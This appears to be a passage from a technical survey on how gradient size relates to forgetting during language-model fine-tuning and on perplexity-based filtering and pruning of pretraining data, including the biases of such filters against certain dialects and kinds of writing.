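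Real models lose much of the error vector in this way because the vocabulary is far larger than the hidden state. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) split the gradient at the scores into a part that reaches the hidden state and a part that does not. In five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, the lost part had 95–99% of the original length. The two parts are at right angles, so the surviving part was 14–31% as long as the original, consistent with their reported cosine similarities of about 0.1 to 0.3.

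Godey and Artzi consider this a serious obstacle to learning, because models with a more restricted last layer trained more slowly. Murugan (2026) disputes that in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* In a very small model, restricting only the gradient sent back to the earlier layers raised the validation loss by 0.06, while restricting the last layer itself raised it by 0.18. The part of the error vector that does not reach the hidden state also trains the last layer, and removing it from that layer's updates raised another small model's loss from 2.26 to 2.89. Murugan's larger model had only 2.26 million parameters, while Godey and Artzi's had two billion, so the dispute remains unresolved for models of realistic size. Either way, the error vector's length is a poor guide to how strong a correction the earlier layers receive.

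*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers, each weighted according to its reward. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solving logic puzzles, the size of a token's gradient over all the weights was nevertheless roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

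They also prove that the size of the gradient for one token, at any layer, lies between fixed multiples of 1 − p and √2(1 − p). The proof assumes that each layer's Jacobian stretches vectors by a factor between two constants. The upper limit follows from that assumption, but the lower limit is doubtful at the last layer, which can cancel part or all of an error vector, as the two identical tokens show. The proportionality is better treated as a measurement on one model and task than as a general law.

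### The square-root bound on forgetting

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) relates the loss on the training text to forgetting, defined as the rise in the mean loss on old tasks after one update. Its theorem assumes that the inputs and weights stay within a bounded region during fine-tuning and that the network's activation functions have bounded first and second derivatives. Under these assumptions, a constant M bounds the Jacobian, G bounds the gradient of any log-probability, and H bounds how fast that gradient changes as the weights move.

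The proof first bounds the error vector. Its length is at most the sum of its absolute entries, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about distances between distributions, bounds that sum by √(2 × loss). Multiplying by M gives a bound on the gradient for one token. The gradient of a batch is an average over tokens and sequences, so its length can't exceed the average of theirs. The average of square roots is in turn no larger than the square root of the average. Hence

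length of the batch gradient ≤ M · √(2L), where L is the mean loss of the batch

The second half of the proof looks at any old text. One update of plain gradient descent moves the weights by η times the batch gradient. The log-probability of the old text changes by at most G times that distance, plus a correction for curvature of at most H/2 times its square. Substituting the bound on the gradient gives

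forgetting in one update ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

with C₁ = √2 · G · M and C₂ = H · M². When the learning rate is small, the first term dominates. Prashant and colleagues use the result to justify a schedule, FINCH, that lowers the learning rate when the loss is high.

This is an upper bound, and the paper states that showing it to be tight was not a goal. The derivation assumes the worst case at each step, with the gradients of different tokens all pointing the same way and the update raising the loss on the old text as fast as any update of its length could. The constants are also unknown and could be enormous for a real network. A batch with a higher loss therefore has a higher upper bound on forgetting, but does not necessarily cause more forgetting.

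The square root itself is also looser than necessary for ordinary training, where the target at each position is a single token. The error vector is then at most √2(1 − p) long, and √(2 × loss) is always more than 1.5 times that. For the first token of the example the two limits are 0.14 and 0.46, and for the fourth they are 1.39 and 2.80. Using the limit on the mean of 1 − p from above, the same argument gives

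length of the batch gradient ≤ √2 · M · (1 − 1/perplexity)

where the perplexity is the exponential of L. The two bounds behave differently at both ends. Cutting a low loss to a quarter halves the square root but cuts the new limit to about a quarter. At high loss the new limit levels off, while the square root keeps rising. Once L exceeds 1, which is a perplexity of 2.72, the square-root bound is weaker than the plain fact that no error vector is longer than √2.

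Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each at a range of learning rates. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained with higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the base model. Along each of the first 100 updates, the rotation grew about linearly with the step size while the loss fell by less and less, so larger steps caused more rotation for the same reduction in loss.

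The main term of the theorem does not predict this. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the sum of η√L about the same and shrinks only the smaller second term. The final fine-tuning loss is therefore not enough to determine how much a model has forgotten.

### Gradients measured on familiar and unfamiliar text

Li, Li and Zhou (2024) measured gradients directly in *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*. They sampled 500 examples per task and computed the gradients in every attention layer of five base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. They measured each gradient's size by its nuclear norm, which adds up the strengths of the gradient's separate directions.

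The closest test of familiarity used Wikipedia articles sorted by page views. Rarely read articles gave much larger gradients than popular ones, and their gradients varied more from layer to layer. This fits the idea that familiar text needs less correction, since popular facts probably appear many times in pretraining data. But true and false answers about the same topics gave almost identical gradients, so a small gradient was a sign that the kind of text was familiar but not evidence that its content was true.

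The contrast was larger for reasoning data. Training on bare answers to mathematics and commonsense questions produced much larger gradients, which varied more between layers, than training on detailed reasoning written by GPT-4o. In one set of attention weights in Qwen2-1.5B, the mean change in gradient size from one layer to the next was 17.3 for bare answers to mathematics questions, 2.4 with short reasoning and 0.6 with detailed reasoning. The proposed explanation is that each step of a detailed solution makes the next more predictable.

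Length could be part of the reason. The loss is a mean over the response, and errors on different tokens partly cancel, so a response of a few tokens tends to have a larger gradient even if its tokens are no less likely. The study tested Wikipedia responses of length 100, 500 and 1,000 and found no effect of length. But even the shortest of these is far longer than a single answer letter, so the test does not rule out an effect in very short responses, where it would be strongest.

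Replacing correct answers with wrong ones changed the gradient by less than 1% when the examples gave answers without reasoning, presumably because the model couldn't solve the problem in one step and assigned right and wrong answers about the same probability. Shuffling sentences of detailed reasoning between examples made the gradients clearly larger, with an average relative difference between 0.41 and 0.50 on a commonsense dataset.

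*How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, a follow-up by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), compared the 200 best and 200 worst examples of an instruction dataset under several quality scores. In the attention value weights of Qwen2.5-7B, the gradients had a nuclear norm, a measure of their size, of 2.1 for examples that a reward model rated highly and 7.8 for those it rated poorly. The norm was also smaller for instructions that GPT-4o rated as difficult (3.1) than for easy ones (6.8). An example that GPT-4o rates as difficult can therefore still need little correction in the model that trains on it.

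On Magpie, a cleaner dataset, gradient size barely distinguished good examples from bad, but effective rank still did. Effective rank counts the directions in a gradient, much as perplexity counts equally likely choices, and is calculated as the exponential of the entropy of the directions' relative strengths. In the first dataset, it was 113 for highly rated examples and 37 for poorly rated ones. Length may again contribute to this difference, since each gradient is a sum of one term per token position, and a short example has few terms to spread over different directions.

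### How learning one answer changes others

Two gradients of the same length can have very different effects on a third text. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, separate the parts. To a first approximation, one update changes the log-probabilities in another context by

−η × A × K × error vector

K is the product of the Jacobians for the two contexts and measures how similarly the model treats them. A uses the model's current prediction to convert changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. Even the longest error vector barely changes the other text's log-probabilities if K is close to zero, while a short one can still affect them if K is large.

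They tested this by fine-tuning Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of various other answers to 500 of the questions. The trained answers became steadily more likely. Rephrasings, rejected answers and even unrelated English sentences, none of which were used in training, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Random sequences of words became less likely from the start.

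The reversal has two causes. Training on one answer raises the probability of similar ones, but this effect weakens as the error vectors shrink. The probabilities of all answers must also add up to 1, so a higher probability for the trained answer leaves less for the rest. Preferred answers to other training questions became more likely throughout, because the model was training on those answers too. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one source of hallucination, because a fine-tuned model may answer one question with phrases or facts it learned for another.

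The effect is different when training lowers an answer's probability, as preference tuning does with rejected answers. Reversing the error vector raises every other token's score in proportion to its probability, so the most likely token's score rises most. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, a small step against the last one raises only the probability of the first. The middle two become less likely even though the step didn't target them. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such negative gradients, but *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that they also occur in reinforcement learning and in unlearning, where training tries to remove something from a model.

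Training a model on some tokens can change the probabilities of other tokens more than training on those other tokens directly. When Yang and colleagues updated their model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more than when they updated only on the tokens above 0.75. In normal training, slightly fewer than half of the likely tokens that should have become more probable did so.

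### Cancellation across tokens

An update uses the average gradient of thousands of tokens, so large contributions can cancel each other. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that tokens with a probability below 0.2 gave a gradient 4.09 times as long as the gradient from all tokens, while tokens above 0.8 gave one half as long. If these gradients are parts of the same sum, the other tokens must cancel most of the unlikely tokens' gradient. If the study averaged each group separately, the figures show only that unlikely tokens have larger gradients. Reinforcement learning also has more cancellation than supervised fine-tuning, because some answers receive negative weights.

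The size of these contributions does not show whether they are useful. Yang and colleagues gave unlikely tokens less weight or updated on them separately, and combining the two methods improved results on logic puzzles by 46.2%. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that performance fell when unlikely tokens were left out. The findings are compatible if the model needs to learn something from unlikely tokens but, at full weight, they interfere with what it learns from other tokens.

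### What the optimizer changes

Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's step by a running average of the recent size of its gradient. If every gradient in a run were ten times smaller, the steps would be almost the same. So a fine-tuning set on which all gradients are small does not change the weights proportionally less. The size of each step depends more on how large a gradient is compared with recent ones, and on whether successive gradients point in the same direction, since Adam also averages their directions over time. The theorem of Prashant and colleagues covers plain gradient descent, but their experiments use AdamW, and they do not resolve this difference.

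Adam's rescaling matters most for rare tokens. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) splits the gradient for a token's output vector into two terms. One is a background term from all the positions where the model gave the token some probability, and the other comes from the positions where the token occurred. For a rare token, the background term is usually small early in training, so the gradient comes mainly from the few occurrences, divided by the batch size. If a token occurs once in 1,000 positions, the error vector there can be close to its maximum length and still barely change the token's output vector under plain gradient descent. Adam enlarges the step because the gradients for that output vector are usually small.

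Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set maximum to that maximum while keeping its direction, is one possible way to limit the damage from surprising batches. Prashant and colleagues tried it while teaching Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors. Lowering the maximum from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average drop on four general benchmarks only from 9.6 to 8.3 points, and accuracy on the new facts fell from 83.5% to 81.8%. At 0.0001, the drop was 4.6 points, but accuracy was only 58.5%, compared with 53.5% before training.

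Adam's rescaling probably explains why moderate clipping did so little. If clipping shortens nearly every gradient by a similar factor, Adam's division largely restores the size of the step. The division no longer does this when gradients approach the small constant, normally 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Spread evenly over four billion weights, a gradient of length 0.01 is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per weight, and one of length 0.001 is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Accuracy on the new facts fell sharply, to 71.8%, when the maximum length was lowered from 0.01 to 0.001. Llama-3-8B did better on the same test. A maximum of 0.001 reduced its average drop from 9.0 to 3.6 points, while accuracy on the new facts fell from 83.3% to 78.0%.

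## Perplexity as a test of text quality

A language model learns to predict whatever text it trains on, including spam and garbled pages, so developers filter web text before pretraining. One method is to train a reference model on text they consider good, then keep the web pages on which it has low perplexity. This takes little compute and needs no examples of bad text, but it works only if the pages the reference model predicts well are also the ones worth training on.

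### CCNet

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose February 2019 snapshot held about 3 billion pages. The pipeline first removes duplicate paragraphs, such as menus and cookie warnings, which make up 70% of the text. A classifier then identifies each page's language, and the pipeline discards pages where the classifier's confidence is too low. For each of 48 languages, a reference model trained on that language's Wikipedia computes the perplexity of every paragraph. The pipeline then splits each language's text by perplexity into three equal parts, called the head (lowest), the middle and the tail (highest).

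The reference models are 5-gram models, which estimate a token's probability from the four tokens before it by counting how often such sequences occur in Wikipedia. If a sequence never occurs there, the model uses the counts of shorter ones. These models run on ordinary processors, and scoring took only 13% of the computing time in the pipeline's main stage. Many later filters use the same software library, KenLM.

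The English model was trained on about 44 times as much Wikipedia text as the Gujarati one, and the distribution of perplexities differed widely between languages. Wenzek and colleagues attributed these differences more to the size of each Wikipedia than to the quality of the web pages, so they set separate cut-offs for each language. As a result, the head always contains a third of a language's text, whatever its quality.

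To test the split, they trained word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) on each part and used them to solve analogies. In English, accuracy was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. In Polish, it was 65.3%, 62.8% and 59.9%. The score is clearly related to usefulness, though in English it distinguished the worst third from the rest much better than it distinguished the other two thirds from each other.

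Wenzek and colleagues nevertheless did not remove any text based on its perplexity. News articles and other well-written text mostly ended up in the low-perplexity head, and keyword lists had high perplexity. But the high-perplexity tail also contained valid text, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon, and they thought some of it could be useful for particular applications.

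### Likeness to the reference text

The perplexity of a page under a language model trained on Wikipedia measures how well Wikipedia's word sequences predict the page. Using it to measure quality assumes that good text resembles Wikipedia.

It isn't a pure measure of likeness either. For text from a given source, the reference model's loss is on average

mean loss = H + D

where H is the entropy of the source and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions are from the source's true probabilities. Suppose one website has an entropy of 4 and a divergence of 1, and another has an entropy of 2 and a divergence of 2.5. The second website is less like Wikipedia, but its loss is 4.5 instead of 5, so the filter prefers it. This is why repetitive text can pass as good.

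Using Wikipedia as the reference text also causes problems in languages whose Wikipedia is poor. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) trained small models on the Wikipedias of 50 languages, before and after cleaning. Cleaning improved the Cebuano model's performance on a topic classification task by 12%, mostly because removing duplicates eliminated most of the bot-written articles. A perplexity filter trained on the uncleaned Cebuano Wikipedia would favour pages that resemble those articles.

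In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined which kinds of English web pages a filter like CCNet's keeps and removes. They collected 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, took another page from each site and ran ten filters on these pages. When the Wikipedia perplexity filter kept only the best-scoring 10% of all pages, it kept 24% of those from legal sites and 20% of those from research and university sites. When it removed the worst-scoring 10%, it removed 24% of pages from women's fashion sites and 23% from online shops. Many pages on such sites consist of product names and specifications, and their original content may have been mostly pictures.

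The perplexity filter largely measured whether a page contained ordinary English sentences. Across the 50 topics in the study, its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with those of a program that detects English, but only 0.38 with those of a quality classifier trained on Wikipedia. The classifier learns what distinguishes Wikipedia from other web text, so a phrase like "at the end of the", which is common in both, barely affects its score but lowers perplexity.

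### Speech, poetry, code and nonsense

Filters don't necessarily penalize speech, although Wenzek and colleagues found chatty comments in the tail. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, including a perplexity filter, on three kinds of African American Language: transcribed conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 were more likely to keep the conversations than the lyrics or tweets. The conversations probably contain less of the slang common in lyrics and tweets, so vocabulary may matter more than whether the text is transcribed speech.

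Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3 and applied it to Pulitzer Prize-winning books. It scored the poetry and plays lower than the fiction and non-fiction, and even lower than a collection of self-published novels. A perplexity filter would probably also penalize poetry, since unusual sequences of words raise perplexity.

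Code is the clearest case of a filter removing something useful. Seo and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on Dolma, a mostly English dataset that is 13% code. The model trained without further filtering scored 13.22 on symbolic problems, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the one trained after perplexity filtering scored 7.91. On a task that requires closing brackets in the right order, the score fell from 13.0 to 0.6. But when they repeated the experiment on a dataset consisting mainly of code, perplexity filtering raised the average on six symbolic tasks from 9.51 to 11.21, though it slightly lowered the average for a 137-million-parameter model, from 10.15 to 9.82. The damage on Dolma therefore seems to come from scoring code with a model trained mostly on English.

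Perplexity filters also miss some kinds of junk. A 5-gram model uses only four tokens of context, so nonsense can pass if each short stretch of it looks normal. Larger reference models do better. Seo and colleagues scored pages with a 137-million-parameter model and with a filter based on token frequency. The pages that only the model scored as extreme mostly looked grammatical but were meaningless on closer reading. Some lists of nouns, however, were extreme by token frequency but not by perplexity.

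### Whose writing the filters discard

Gururangan and colleagues also applied their copy of the GPT-3 classifier to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. The classifier uses logistic regression to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random web text. Articles from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher on average.

Each effect was small. The average score rose by one percentage point with a doubling of local home values, a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree, or a 14-point increase in the urban share of the population. Together, school and neighbourhood characteristics explained 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered far more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food.

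The scores were also poorly related to other standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources had nearly the same distribution of scores. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question predicted the scores much better. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because any choice of reference text favours some people's language.

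The best evidence on perplexity itself comes from Lucy and colleagues. Their Wikipedia perplexity filter favoured people in prestigious occupations, though the relationship was weak. It kept 30% of pages from law clerks' sites when it kept 10% of pages overall, and removed 17% of pages from jewellery designers' sites when it removed 10% overall. It did not favour richer countries. Like nearly all the other filters, it favoured individuals' pages over those of organizations, even on the same topic. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, since organizations can afford editors.

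"He be driving", meaning that he drives habitually, is grammatical in African American Language but rare in Wikipedia, so a model trained on Wikipedia would give it a high loss. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove pages in African American Language than pages in White Mainstream English.

That figure probably reflects more than dialect, because a classifier trained on tweets had sorted the pages. When speakers of African American Language checked the classifier's results on a different web dataset, they found features of their dialect in only 31% of the texts it gave a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter may remove for good reason. Two of the three filters that did not disfavour the dialect were classifiers that used Wikipedia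 as their example of good text, so a formal reference text does not always produce the expected bias.

The problem can be worse for small languages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that standard pipelines remove minority dialects and low-resource languages because language detection is unreliable for them or the perplexity model overfits a small corpus. CCNet's separate cut-offs for each language protect that language's share of the data, but not its dialects.

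### Adding a model of bad text

A politely written advertisement contains many of the same phrases as good prose, so a model of good text alone may predict it well. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking KenLM*, give the example of an online casino's advertisement that passed such a filter. They added a second KenLM model trained on bad text and combined the two perplexities:

score = α · (P_good − μ_good) / σ_good − (1 − α) · (P_bad − μ_bad) / σ_bad

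P is a page's perplexity under each model, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that model's perplexities, and α is 0.7. Lower scores are better. Suppose an advertisement and a textbook page are both one standard deviation below the mean under the good-text model, but under the bad-text model the advertisement is two standard deviations below the mean and the textbook page is one above it. The advertisement scores −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, and the textbook page scores −0.7 − 0.3 = −1.0. The combined score therefore favors the textbook page, even though both pages have the same perplexity under the good-text model.

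The good-text model was trained on 300,000 samples of research papers and 300,000 of textbook-style writing, and the bad-text model on a million tweets and about 776,000 spam messages. Kim and colleagues scored 211 million web pages with each method and kept the best 30%. They then measured how many of the pages that a more expensive classifier rated as highly educational were in that 30%. The best 30% included 55% of these pages with the usual Wikipedia model, 71% with the good-text model, and 82% with the good-text and bad-text models together. With a fastText classifier, a fast program that classifies text by its words and short phrases, it included 75% when the classifier was trained on the same good and bad text. Adding the bad-text model raised the processing cost from $1.42 to $2.50.

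Hate speech worked less well as the bad text than tweets or spam, probably because it differs so much from ordinary web pages. A bad-text model is most useful when it is trained on the kind of junk the filter will encounter.

Kim and colleagues did not train a language model on the filtered pages, so the experiment shows only that the pair finds educational text. A model trained on papers and textbooks has an obvious advantage in that test. Wikipedia filters may also remove informal writing as a side effect, but treating tweets as bad text makes removing it an explicit aim.

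### Perplexity against classifiers

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens of filtered data for each of several filters, keeping the training recipe fixed. They scored each model on Core, the average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Filter | Core |
|---|---|
| None beyond the baseline's rules and deduplication | 27.5 |
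| PageRank (how likely other pages are to link to the page) | 26.1 |
| Removal of pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier using text embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| Average of the model's top output scores | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

Simple rules and deduplication had already removed much of the junk from the baseline's web text. Perplexity filtering still added 1.5 points and beat several more elaborate methods. The reference model was trained on Wikipedia, books and research papers. It was a transformer with 154 million parameters, so it could use much more context than CCNet's 5-gram models.

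The fastText classifier scored another 1.2 points higher, but it also used different reference text. Its good examples were 100,000 instruction-and-answer pairs from the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset and a similar number of well-rated answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The perplexity model was not trained on either set. In a separate comparison with seven-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues changed only the classifier's good examples. The Core score was 41.0 with the instructions and forum answers, 35.7 with Wikipedia, and 38.3 with no classifier.

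Filtering for likeness to Wikipedia therefore made the training data worse. The choice of examples of good text changed results by more than 5 points, far more than the gap between perplexity and fastText in the smaller test. That gap may come more from the reference text than from the method. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not adequately measure how much results vary between training runs.

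The best classifier also makes strange mistakes. Seo and colleagues trained one in the same way, and it gave well-written news about companies donating to the fight against COVID-19 a 0% probability of being good, and some meaningless strings of symbols a 100% probability. News is common in the web text used as bad examples, while the good examples contain a lot of code and mathematics.

Studies also disagree about how strictly to filter. With the fastText classifier, Li and colleagues got the best results by keeping only the top 10% of pages. The Core score fell from 41.0 to 39.8 when they kept 15%, and to 38.7 when they kept 20%. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, found that looser filtering worked better with perplexity. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from Nemotron-CC, a large dataset of web and synthetic text. Average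 accuracy on five tasks was 62.7% when they used only the top-ranked 100 billion tokens, 63.2% with a random selection and 63.9% when they sampled from the top 700 billion.

He et al. attribute this to a lack of variety. For the quality scores they examined, top-ranked texts were more alike than texts from a wider range of the ranking. The starting data could also explain part of the disagreement, because if other filters have already removed most of the junk, a stricter cut mainly removes good text.

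### Token frequencies alone

Seo and colleagues propose a filter that needs no language model. It calculates each token's prior, its probability without any context, by dividing the token's count in the corpus by the total number of tokens. For each document, it computes the mean of the log priors and the standard deviation of the priors, and it discards documents far from the corpus median on either measure.

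The reasoning comes from linguistics. Words such as "the" and "is" are very frequent, most nouns and verbs are much rarer, and normal prose mixes them in fairly stable proportions. Pages full of line breaks have an unusually high mean token frequency, pages of foreign characters have an unusually low one, and lists of nouns have an unusual standard deviation.

How this relates to perplexity follows from splitting the loss on each token:

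−ln p(token | context) = −ln p(token) − ln [ p(token | context) / p(token) ]

The first term on the right is the loss from the prior alone, and the second is the reduction due to context. The mean log prior measures only the first. It doesn't depend on word order, so shuffling a document's tokens leaves it unchanged even though the result is gibberish. When each measure was used to discard the most extreme 10% of documents, about half of the documents discarded by perplexity were also discarded by mean log prior, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

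Seo and colleagues used each method to select half of a 6-billion-token sample of Dolma, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table gives scores on 20 benchmarks, with 0 again meaning chance performance, and the filtering time. The DSIR method compares the frequencies of words and word pairs with those in a reference text, here Wikipedia and books.

| Filter | Average | Language understanding | Symbolic problems | Filtering time |
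|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 6.14 | 13.22 | – |
| fastText | 7.09 | 6.89 | 11.93 | 3.6 hours |
| DSIR | 7.56 | 7.31 | 12.67 | 4 hours |
| Perplexity | 8.22 | 7.34 | 7.91 | 216 GPU hours |
| Token frequencies | 9.20 | 10.31 | 11.13 | 0.25 hours |

The frequency filter's lead over perplexity came entirely from language understanding and symbolic problems. Perplexity was slightly better on world knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

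The paper describes the frequency filter as about 1,000 times faster, but this compares 15 minutes on 40 CPUs with the combined time of eight GPUs. Those GPUs ran for 27 hours, so the elapsed time differs by a factor of about 100. Most of the 27 hours went on training the reference model, which would not have to be retrained for every new batch of pages. A KenLM filter would also have needed far less compute than the transformer.

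More importantly, the perplexity filter in this comparison differs from the kind CCNet introduced. Its reference model was trained on a random part of Dolma itself instead of on text chosen for quality, and the filter discarded documents with very low or very high perplexity. The frequency filter therefore beat a filter that keeps typical text, but the experiment did not test whether it would beat one that keeps text resembling a good reference.

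Discarding both extremes can remove valuable text. Seo and colleagues mixed questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark of academic knowledge and reasoning, into Dolma and then kept the middle half of the documents. The perplexity filter retained 29% of the questions and the frequency filter 63%, while a random selection would have retained 50%.

The frequency filter is still weak on languages that are rare in a corpus. In the test described earlier, it rejected Chinese text when an English corpus contained very little of it. Seo and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a model can't learn a language from a few pages. They repeated the test with Turkish, counting the most extreme 10% of documents as noise. The filter classed 50% of the Turkish text as noise when there was 1% as much Turkish as English, 20% when there was a fifth as much, and still 13% when the amounts were equal.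 But a page's value for training doesn't depend only on how much similar text is in one corpus, and a developer who wants a multilingual model would do better to filter each language separately, as CCNet does.

### What open datasets use

Li and colleagues chose the fastText classifier for their open dataset, DCLM-Baseline, which contains 3.8 trillion tokens. They report that the later open datasets Nemotron-CC and OLMo 2 built on their benchmark or methods. FineWeb-Edu, another large open dataset, was filtered with a classifier trained on a language model's ratings of how educational a page is.

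Perplexity is still used as one check among several, particularly outside English. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a pipeline that produces synthetic pretraining text in Indian languages, uses a perplexity filter to check fluency, along with quality classifiers and rules against repetition and offensive content. The classifiers rejected only 3.4% of the output, and the paper notes that they need training data from each domain. A perplexity model, by contrast, needs only ordinary text in the language.

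Filtering with a classifier instead of perplexity can also remove some groups' writing disproportionately. Deas and colleagues' dialect detector labelled about 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the subset a classifier selected for educational value.

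## Perplexity as a measure of difficulty in pretraining data

CCNet's filter scores web pages with a model trained on Wikipedia, so a low perplexity suggests that a page resembles Wikipedia. The meaning changes if the reference model is trained on a random part of the dataset it will score. Its loss on any kind of text is still the entropy of that text plus a divergence, but the divergence is now small for kinds of text that are common in the dataset. The loss on these kinds is mostly the unpredictability of the text itself, plus whatever a model of that size could not learn. Ankner and colleagues therefore treat perplexity as an estimate of difficulty, with lower perplexity indicating an easier text.

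*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that difficulty has no generally accepted definition and that perplexity is widely used as a stand-in. Perplexity is an ambiguous measure of difficulty because a small model may give the same high perplexity to a proof too advanced for it and to a page of scrambled characters. A larger model can learn something useful only from the proof.

### Scoring a dataset with its own model

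The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the dataset at random into two parts.
2. Train a small reference model on the first part.
3. Compute the reference model's perplexity on every text in the second part, and rank the texts.
4. Keep the low, middle or high band of the ranking.
5. Train the target model from scratch on the texts in that band.

At a selection ratio of 0.5, the low band is the easiest half of the texts and the high band is the hardest half. The middle band runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so it shares half its texts with each of the other two.

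### Which band works best

Marion and colleagues compared the three bands on 7.6 billion tokens from Common Crawl's May 2022 snapshot, after rule-based filters had removed repetitive and toxic pages. They kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the text, trained models with 124 million parameters on each selection, and measured perplexity on 266 million held-out tokens from the same snapshot. Their reference models had between 124 million and 52 billion parameters. The larger ones were existing models from the company Cohere, trained on much bigger web datasets, so they only loosely match the procedure above.

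Keeping the middle band worked best. With the 52-billion-parameter reference model, training on the middle 50% of the data lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Each 124-million-parameter model trained on 33 billion tokens in total, so training made 4.4 passes over the full dataset but more than 14 over the middle 30%.

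Training on the easiest text gave the worst results, especially when a larger reference model selected it. The paper's low-perplexity examples for the largest reference model are all website terms and conditions. Many sites copy such text almost word for word, so a model needs few examples to learn it.

Marion and colleagues repeated the test with target models of 1.5 billion parameters, and the improvement over no pruning reached 1.5%. At this size, discarding text at random could also beat training on everything, so part of the gain did not come from perplexity. Selecting by perplexity still beat random selection at every ratio.

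Ankner and colleagues tested two datasets, the Pile and Dolma. General web text makes up 16% of the Pile, and the rest comes from sources such as research papers, code and legal documents. Dolma is 81% web text from Common Crawl. They trained a 125-million-parameter reference model on 26 billion tokens. They judged the target models by accuracy on 33 tasks, where 0 again means chance performance. The table gives the averages for target models with one billion parameters.

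| Training data | Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Low-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| High-perplexity half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

Easy text was again the worst choice, but the best band differed between datasets. The middle band, which helped most on Dolma, did slightly worse on the Pile than no pruning. The band also mattered more than the selection ratio. All six of these settings beat no pruning: keeping the hardest 25%, 50% and 75% of the Pile scored 15.74, 15.62 and 14.28, and keeping the middle 25%, 50% and 75% of Dolma scored 14.85, 15.35 and 14.82.

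Ankner and colleagues chose the best band using the same tasks on which they report results, and they ran each experiment only twice, so the figures for the chosen bands may be slightly too high. The three-billion-parameter models are a better test because the bands were already fixed. These models' average score rose from 18.63 to 20.67 on the Pile and from 19.20 to 19.79 on Dolma.

### The cost of scoring and the effect of longer training

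The three-billion-parameter model trained on hard Pile text reached the baseline's final score in 1.45 times fewer steps, and the factor for the smaller model was 1.31. On Dolma, the factor was 1.14 for the larger model and 1.29 for the smaller one.

These figures leave out the compute used for scoring. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and scoring takes about two. By that estimate, training the reference model and scoring twice as much text as the target model needs would add about 5% to the compute for the three-billion-parameter run and about 25% for the one-billion-parameter run. Pruning reduced the smaller model's training steps on the Pile by about 24%, so it would save little or no compute overall unless several models used the same scores.

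Ankner and colleagues trained most of these models on 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Developers often train for much longer. When the smaller model was trained for five times as long, its gain from pruning shrank slightly on the Pile, from 1.89 to 1.74, and much more on Dolma, from 1.51 to 0.84.

### Other measures of difficulty

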